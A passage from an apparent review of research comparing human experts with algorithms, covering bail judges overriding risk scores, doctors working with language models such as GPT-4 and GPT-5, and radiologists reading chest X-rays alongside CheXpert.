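Bail hearings test overrides on a much larger scale than the early experiments did, and with real consequences. Police in the United States arrest over 10 million people a year, and soon after an arrest a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision, or set money bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they can't pay. Researchers usually group these options into release and detention.

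Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates from past cases how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. The score doesn't predict guilt, and bail judges aren't supposed to consider guilt either, so researchers can measure judges and algorithms on the same scale.

### The missing outcomes

Court records show what released defendants did, but nobody knows what the detained ones would have done. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, call this the selective labels problem. ("Labels" is the machine-learning term for the recorded outcomes that a model learns from.)

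Researchers can make an algorithm look better than it is by ignoring the judge's private information. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 80 of them, and 8 of those miss a court date. A researcher who assumes that the other 20 would also have missed court 10% of the time will conclude that an algorithm that released all 100 would have had 10 failures. But if the judge had heard something worrying about each of those 20, and half of them would have missed court, the algorithm would have had 18 failures.

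Kleinberg and colleagues complain that the psychologists who compared experts with formulas largely ignored this problem. It affected the Pennsylvania parole study, for example.

Researchers have to guess what a defendant would have done only when the judge jailed someone whom the algorithm would have released. If the judge released someone whom the algorithm would have jailed, the records show what that person did.

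### Judges against a model in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues used arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, which included 758,027 cases with a release decision. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and 15% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law tells bail judges to consider only this risk, so the researchers trained their model to predict it. (They call it "crime" for short, which is easy to misread.)

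The model used each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. It consisted of many small decision trees, each of which sorted defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree after the first focused on the cases that the earlier ones had predicted worst. The researchers trained the model on 443,751 cases and tested it on 110,938 others.

Among the riskiest 1% of defendants, the model predicted that 62.6% would fail to appear. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognised it and released these people anyway because they were reluctant to jail anyone.

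Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones who heard similar cases. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges had ranked defendants as the model did, all their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

The extra detentions reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. The judges could have reduced failures by 20.1% by detaining the same number of extra people, starting with those at highest predicted risk. This comparison avoids guessing what jailed people would have done if released, because the model only adds detentions to those the lenient judges already made. It assumes that lenient judges aren't unusually good at spotting dangers that the records leave out, and Kleinberg and colleagues report evidence that they aren't.

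The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model makes every decision. In the published version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimate that the model could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. For this simulation, they did have to guess what jailed defendants would have done, based on the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They report similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about information that was available to the judges but missing from the model.

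A second dataset covered 151,461 people arrested for felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. In that dataset, the model could have reduced misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) by 18.8% at the same release rate, or reduced jailing by 24.5% at the same rate of misconduct.

These are estimates of what full automation could achieve, which the researchers weren't proposing. They expected courts to use such a model as advice that judges might not always follow.

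Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's experiment on a large scale. They trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, then ranked defendants for release by how likely a judge was to release them. This model did much better than the judges. Whatever made the judges depart from their usual patterns, such as a defendant's appearance or their own mood, made their decisions worse on average.

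Other work on New York gives a more cautious estimate. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

### Judges who had seen the score

The New York judges had a recommendation from a six-item checklist but never saw the model's predictions, so the study can't show how judges would have used those predictions. Angelova and colleagues studied overrides directly in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges received both a risk score and a recommendation. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

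The city's algorithm was a simple points system that rated each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each on a scale from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. To do this, they use differences between judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

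Judges in the city work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Different judges therefore see similar defendants on average.

If one judge had released every defendant whose score falls below some cutoff, no outcomes would be missing, and the misconduct rate among the defendants she released would be the average for the whole group. Where there is no such judge, the researchers plot each judge's rate against the share of the group she released, fit a straight line to the points, and extend it to 100%. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see 10% misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 11%, the line reaches 12% at full release.

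The line reached 14.7% for all defendants in the city and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. The researchers repeated this for a range of cutoffs to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%.

One study found that judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at their own release rates, and about 10% did better.

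Nearly 70% of judges did worse than a lottery that releases defendants at random. The expected misconduct rate under such a lottery is 14.7%, however many people it releases, while the rate among the people judges released was 15.9%.

For every 1,000 defendants, the algorithm recommended detaining about 160, and judges released 86 of them. It recommended releasing the other 840, and judges detained about 100 of them. Judges therefore released nearly as many people as the algorithm recommended, so the loss came from which people they released. Based on the study's averages, about 29% of the 86 later missed court or were arrested again. Only about 10% of the 100 whom judges detained would have done so, if the extended line is right.

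These figures come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In the abstract, they again report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, 10% did better, and most made overrides no better than random. The abstract doesn't include the 2.4 points or the exact share of judges who did worse than a lottery.

The shares are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way for the 90% and about 28 points for the nearly 70%. So it's unclear whether about a fifth of judges beat the algorithm or almost none do. Still, the differences between judges don't seem to be mostly luck. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

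### How the better judges differed

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those very likely to do worse than the algorithm and those with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. They also had similar experience, politics and demographics, though former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

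The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than the model of them, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges did better than theirs, which suggests they had useful private information and knew how to use it.

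Most of this information was in the written report that judges receive before the hearing. It describes the charge in detail, gives the defendant's address and telephone number, and sometimes lists aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

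The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Sometimes a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial, usually after a different judge released him. In the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, while the better judges' release rate barely changed. Across all judges, misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably after these cases, so the judges don't seem to have chosen the extra detentions well.

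In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight than the others to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to set bail, and less weight to race. In court, the better judges set money bail less often and were more likely to order drug treatment or supervision.

This last difference makes it less clear that these judges are better at prediction. If treatment or supervision reduces misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at identifying risky defendants. Ordering it would still be useful, but it wouldn't make her predictions more accurate.

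The judges also had little private information. They generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant any questions. The study is therefore good evidence about officials who read a file alongside a score, but weaker evidence about people who have time to question the person in front of them.

### Do judges act on the scores?

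A score can't make judges' decisions better or worse if they ignore it. Angelova and colleagues found that release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so the judges they studied gave the recommendation some weight.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. Kentucky judges already knew whether the state's twelve-question algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, according to McKay, about 90% of defendants were in these two groups, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail.

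After the change, lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 50%, which implies an increase from 32% to about 48%. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, she attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff to the recommendation alone.

The recommendation also affected decisions when the prediction gave judges almost no new information. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had none of the algorithm's risk factors, even though any judge could already see that these defendants were low risk.

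Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who follows an official recommendation to release can share the blame with the people who wrote it. Everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. This may explain why judges became more lenient, but greater leniency doesn't mean they became better at choosing whom to release.

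A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that judges responded much less to risk scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history. It rates the risks of missed hearings and new arrests from 1 to 6 and flags defendants at higher risk of violent crime. Court staff calculated the score for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even.

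The first year provided about 1,890 cases. The judge released defendants without requiring any payment in 74.4% of cases with the score and 74.8% without it. Missed hearings and new arrests were also about equally common in the two groups. The score may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but Imai and colleagues treat the evidence for this as only suggestive.

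The trial compared decisions judges made with the score to decisions they made without it, not to the score alone. Imai and colleagues also asked which decisions would have been best given the harm done by each kind of error. They concluded that the score's recommendations may be too harsh unless a new crime is much worse than jailing someone unnecessarily. So it's far from certain that the county would have done better by following the score every time, since that depends on how much harm one thinks unnecessary detention does.

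Evidence from sentencing is harder to interpret because judges may consider punishment, deterrence and remorse as well as the risk of another crime. A judge who departs from a risk score may therefore not be making a prediction at all. Albright cites Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's work on how judges use risk scores in sentencing as evidence that people may respond to an algorithm differently depending on the age or social position of the person they are judging.

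Albright also describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which arithmetic mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines made the recommended sentence too high or too low. The mistakes affected the sentences judges gave, so the judges apparently did not fully correct them. However, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) concludes from the existing evidence that decision aids have had little or no effect on bail and sentencing decisions.

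### Objections to the bail studies

Judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct in general. For instance, they may care much more about violence than about missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues found that using their model would have reduced every category of crime, including the most violent, even though they trained it only on missed hearings.

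About a third of the judges in Angelova's study produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so a willingness to accept more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally doesn't explain why the others did badly.

Aims that leave no trace in the data are harder to rule out. A judge might release a man because he looks after his children, although the law doesn't allow this. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm separately by defendants' race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But these comparisons can't detect sympathy based on facts that nobody recorded.

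Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little. The comparison at equal release rates removes the effect of an election if it only makes a judge stricter, but if it changes whom she chooses to detain, the comparison counts this as poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges have other aims, the results would show only that they fall short of their legal task, not that they misjudge risk.

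Another objection is that arrest data are biased. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, people who live there are more likely to be arrested again for the same behaviour. An algorithm trained on arrests may then predict policing as well as crime, and a judge who corrects for this would seem to be making mistakes.

Bias in the outcome data is unlikely to explain the judges' poor results, because judges also did worse when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed hearings, which don't depend on where police patrol. Kleinberg's model for New York was also trained on missed hearings. Using this outcome doesn't remove the bias from the algorithms' inputs, since a defendant's record still includes earlier arrests.

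Biased inputs may still affect who suffers from the errors. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes an analysis of COMPAS, a risk score used in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. The score had similar overall error rates for black and white defendants. But among people who were not arrested again, it was more likely to have rated black defendants as high risk than white defendants. So an algorithm can be more accurate than judges and still spread its mistakes unfairly.

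The most technical objection is that the extended line may be wrong. If the differences between judges are ignored, the data in Angelova's study are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm, so the result depends heavily on the method. The researchers tried curved lines and other variations, with similar results. In one version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, and at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

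There is some reason for doubt, though. If 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct, and 15.9% of the 83% who were released did, then the people in jail would have done so only about 9% of the time. This is surprising because the jailed defendants had higher scores on average, and the scores do predict misconduct. One of the curved lines reached 13.5% instead of 14.7%, which would put the figure for jailed defendants at about 2%. That is hard to believe. (The margin of error for this group is about 12 points either way, so their true risk could be much higher.)

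The finding that judges do worse than the algorithm on average would hold even if the estimate of how jailed people would have behaved were far off. The judges would match the algorithm only if the low-scoring people they jailed would have committed misconduct about 27% of the time, nearly twice the rate of the low-scoring people they released. The comparison with a lottery is much more sensitive to error, because the average judge would do as well as a lottery if the people in jail were only as risky as the people who were released.

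## Do doctors who use language models do better than the model alone?

The bail algorithms gave judges one or two scores. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes an answer to almost any question, and a doctor can ask it to explain or reconsider. It may also answer the same question differently each time, so it isn't strictly a mechanical predictor, and researchers usually run it several times on each case.

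The debate about whether doctors improve on these models began with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 50 doctors in the United States. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, a leading model at the time, along with their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only their usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 without the doctors had a median score of 92%.

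### What the first trial measured

These scores cover the doctors' reasoning and proposed next steps as well as their final diagnoses. For each case, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from marked it out of 19. Plausible diagnoses earned up to 3 points, the findings for and against them up to 12, the final diagnosis up to 2 and the next steps up to 2. A doctor could name the right disease and still score badly by writing little about the alternatives. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 did somewhat better than those without it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

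GPT-4 also had human help. The researchers refined a prompt over several attempts, and a doctor on the team entered each case three times without changing GPT-4's answers. The participating doctors weren't trained to write prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used a chatbot at most once. So part of the gap may reflect how well people operated the model rather than what they did with its advice.

GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it (confidence interval 2 to 30). Goh and colleagues don't report a test comparing GPT-4 alone with the doctors who did have it. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because the medians for GPT-4 alone (92%) and the aided doctors (76%) are also 16 points apart. Even *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes some of the same researchers, describes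 the first trial as showing that aided doctors did "significantly worse" than GPT-4 alone.

GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, and the doctors who used it scored 2 points higher, so the gap between GPT-4 and the doctors who used it was roughly 14 points. If the margin of error is about as wide as in the published comparison (14 points either way), the true gap could be from zero to 28 points. GPT-4 probably did better than the doctors who used it, but 18 answers to six cases are too few to tell by how much.

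It's also unclear whether GPT-4 helped the doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the result rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. The trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations for the gap, such as poor prompts or doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

### Treatment decisions

GPT-4 helped doctors more when they had to decide what to do for a patient. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five written cases that had no single right answer. In a sample case, a 72-year-old develops an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery, and the doctor has to decide on tests, blood thinners and follow-up. The cases unfolded in stages, and doctors couldn't change earlier answers.

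Doctors averaged 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Expert panels had listed every answer they considered reasonable, and few people would think of them all, so scores this low don't mean that the doctors failed.

GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The doctors who used it scored 0.9 points lower, with a confidence interval from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher. The doctors gained 6.5 points from using GPT-4, but there is no sign that they did better than GPT-4 alone. The interval is too wide to show that the two were equal, since the doctors could have raised or lowered GPT-4's score by more than 6.5 points. GPT-4 alone gave only 25 answers, five to each case, and even its lead over the unaided doctors was not statistically significant.

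The scoring favoured long answers because wrong statements lost no marks. Answers scored about 0.3 points higher for each extra 100 characters. When the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. A reviewer also rated each answer for possible harm and found little difference between the two groups. The reviewer rated the likelihood of harm as high in 4.2% of answers from doctors with GPT-4 and 2.9% of answers from doctors without it, and as medium in 8.5% and 11.4% respectively.

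### Tools built for doctors

After the first trial, Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might do better with training in writing prompts, or with tools that had suitable prompts built in. Everett and colleagues wrote a long set of instructions that turned GPT-4 into such a tool, and tested it with 70 doctors, using the same six cases and scoring. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The tool then showed where they agreed and disagreed, and gave a critique of each proposed diagnosis. Doctors could discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

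One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own and scored 85%. The other group answered first and scored 82% after seeing the model's analysis. The unaided score of 75% comes from the second group's first answers, so there was no separate control group. Some of the second group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again, as in Leli and Filskov's study of brain damage.

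The paper gives the model's own score as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results, and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. Both groups of doctors scored below all three figures, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Aided doctors scored 76% in the first trial and between 82% and 85% in the second, while unaided doctors scored about 75% and the model about 90% in both. Everett and colleagues credit the design of their tool for the improvement. That is plausible, but their doctors also had more practice with chatbots than those in the first trial, which took place a year earlier.

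When doctors answered first, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis and fell in 12. But this order made the model less independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the model answered first, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. A model that copies the doctor is more likely to share her mistakes, which makes it harder for the two together to do better than the better one alone.

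Language models have also helped doctors in other countries. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested 60 doctors in Pakistan after a course on using AI. The doctors with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. All 60 had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training contributed. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial of 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found that access to GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, improved their answers to written cases.

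### Kidney cases with a newer model

A trial in nephrology, the treatment of kidney disease, shows most clearly how doctors use good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. One group diagnosed difficult written cases, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, and could revise their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

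The doctors were right 37.2% of the time without GPT-5 and 57.5% of the time with it. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. As with the hotel reviews in the first section, the model alone did better than the people using it, but the gap here is bigger.

The doctors didn't write any prompts, so poor prompting can't explain this gap. In 178 cases, a doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors changed to the right diagnosis in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. To make up for those 93, they would have needed to be right in about as many cases where GPT-5 was wrong, but only 69 of their first answers were right in total.

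Wrong suggestions seem to have done little harm. Only one of the 69 right answers became wrong after a doctor saw a wrong suggestion. But the 69 apparently include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so doctors who saw a wrong suggestion probably switched to a wrong answer more often than one time in 69.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The unaided doctors had no other sources to consult, so they may have done worse than they would at work. The doctors were unpaid, and some may not have thought hard about GPT-5's suggestion. The statistical comparison with GPT-5 alone also did not account for each doctor answering several cases.

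### Does the finding still hold?

One trial did find that people using a model beat the model alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed three written cases of joint and immune diseases. Students with ChatGPT-4o put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it, and they also did better than ChatGPT-4o alone. This is surprising, because the students without it were usually wrong. Those with it may have asked useful follow-up questions. But with only three cases, a single case that was hard for the model and easy for the students could account for their whole lead over the model.

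The table also includes two trials from African clinics, which studied real patients and had no model-alone group. They are *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) and *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026). The trials use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

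| Trial | People and cases | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 50 doctors, 6 written cases | GPT-4 chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 92 doctors, 5 written cases | GPT-4 chatbot | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors, 6 written cases | GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (doctor first) | 87–90% |
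| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 doctors, up to 10 written cases | Fixed suggestions from GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Rheumatology trial | 68 medical students, 3 written cases | ChatGPT-4o | 32.4% | 77.5% | Below 77.5% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinical officers, 9,347 real patients | GPT-4o warnings in the medical record | 2.0% of treatments failed | 2.2% of treatments failed | No such group |
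| Abaluck and colleagues | 21 health workers, 450 real patients | Feedback on a draft care plan | 64% of plans had an error | 63% of plans had an error | No such group |

On written cases, qualified doctors with a language model still do no better than the model alone. In all four trials of doctors that made the comparison, the model alone scored higher than doctors using it. There is less evidence that doctors make the model's answers worse. The gap was tiny in the trial of treatment decisions and could have been due to chance in Everett's trial. The kidney trial is the best evidence that doctors make the answers worse, and the first diagnosis trial also suggests this but didn't test it directly.

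Better models could widen the gap. Medical Economics reports that o3, another OpenAI model, put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors working on 302 of those cases did so in 15.9%. The doctors worked without the model's help. The break-even rule suggests that, with its help, they would have needed to be very selective about overruling it.

### What written cases leave out

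In a written case, the doctor has no information about the patient that the model lacks. The person who wrote the case has already asked the questions, examined the patient and decided which facts to include. For the first trial, the researchers replaced telltale terms with plain descriptions. For example, "livedo reticularis", a skin sign that points to a few diseases, became a purple, red, lacy rash. This made the diagnosis harder, but a doctor had still noticed the rash and described it for the model.

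Like Goldberg's judges, the doctors had the same facts as the model and could only weigh them differently. Doctors can still catch the model misreading a fact, as one doctor did in Everett's trial when the model described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever.

Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which suggests that the lack of private information matters. The models beat people in only 33% of the review's head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. So the model's lead over doctors in these trials may be due in large part to the written format.

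In a Spanish trial reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by language models. The simulated patients answered only the questions they were asked, so the doctors had to gather the facts themselves. In about half of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

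The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). When the assistant's suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of them 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see them and 38.8% if the assistant ran unseen in the background. Matches occurred even when the suggestions were hidden because doctors and the assistant often make the same mistake independently. The higher rate with visible suggestions may be a sign of automation bias, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

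This design restores the interview but not the physical examination, because the simulated patient reports what the doctor would have found. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the assistant, and the unaided doctors couldn't look anything up. "The model alone" is also harder to define when someone has to gather the facts. The assistant had only the information that the doctor's questions brought out, so its suggestions depended partly on her skill.

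A model can also ask patients questions. In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AMIE, which interviewed simulated patients by text and did better than primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of the conversation. *Beyond autonomy*, an opinion article that argues for keeping doctors involved, objects that AMIE had unlimited time, no real patients and no responsibility for what happened next. Communicating by text also deprives doctors of much of the information they normally use, such as how the patient looks and moves.

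### Real patients

The largest studies of language models with real patients come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, and the clinician decides how to respond. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had the tool. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

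Abaluck and colleagues point out that a doctor who rates a visit from the notes can't know what the clinician missed or chose not to write down. If a tool leads clinicians to write fuller notes, their care may be rated higher without being better for the patient.

Agweyu and colleagues therefore followed patients for 14 days in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have prevented a few failures per thousand patients, or none. Reviewers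 again rated the notes much more highly when clinicians had used it.

The trial also shows how clinicians responded to the tool's most serious warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of them and judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their decision to follow it or not was unjustified in 72% of cases. This may overstate the number of bad overrides, because the clinicians had met the patients and some may have had good reasons that they didn't record.

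Agreement between clinicians and a model is also a poor guide to accuracy. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians saw a list of diagnoses from an AI system. They chose a diagnosis from the list 84.2% of the time. This figure doesn't show whether they did so because the system was right or because its list influenced them.

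The study by Abaluck and colleagues comes closest to solving the problem with notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers with three years' training saw patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. A doctor then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

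The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and reported that the model had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors who had seen the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. The share was about 1 percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary drugs but included more tests that the doctors considered useless. Laboratory results showed that, with the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and didn't detect significantly more disease.

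Senior academic doctors then reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients on paper. They thought the model's advice had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined the same patients put the reduction at about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement involved patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, or the doctors on site may have known better whether these patients would keep up a more aggressive treatment.

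The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it, so someone who could pick out the good ones would have added a great deal. The health workers followed about a third of all the recommendations. Although they had met the patients, they did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. However, their training was much shorter than a doctor's, and in 77% of cases they said they would normally have referred the patient to one.

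## Do radiologists add accuracy to image-reading AI?

In most of the trials with language models, the doctor and the model worked from the same written facts. Radiologists often have information that the software reading their images lacks. For example, a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood, and it helps to know whether the patient has a cough. Radiologists therefore have a better chance than the doctors in those trials of improving on the algorithm, if they can combine its answer with what they know.

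Image-reading AI gives each scan a score, usually an estimate of how likely the patient is to have a particular condition. The simplest arrangement is to show the score to a radiologist, who then decides. Breast screening offers more options, because in many countries two people read every scan and a panel settles disagreements. The AI can replace one of the two readers. It can also flag scans for another look after both people have read them, as Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. In triage, the score determines how many people read the scan. A clinic could go further and make the AI the only reader of the scans with the lowest scores.

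### Chest X-rays with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

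Most of the radiologists (159) read a different set of 15 cases under each of the four conditions. Another 33, in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 X-rays. It used only the image. Before they started, the radiologists learned how accurate it was and saw its predictions for 50 example patients.

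No definitive test exists for most of the conditions, so five experienced chest radiologists read every case with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if their average probability estimate was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with this panel. This measure probably favours the radiologists being tested, since CheXpert lacked the history that the panel had.

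The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it gives the higher score to the patient with the condition 85% of the time. The best statistical combination of its score and a radiologist's estimate would do so 88% of the time, so the radiologists' estimates contained some additional useful information, but not much.

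When radiologists saw CheXpert's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions but didn't become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. CheXpert was more accurate than most of the radiologists working without it, so most would probably have done better by copying its answers.

The average combines gains and losses. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when CheXpert gave a condition a probability close to zero, and less accurate when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Accuracy also rose among radiologists who were unsure, but fell among those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

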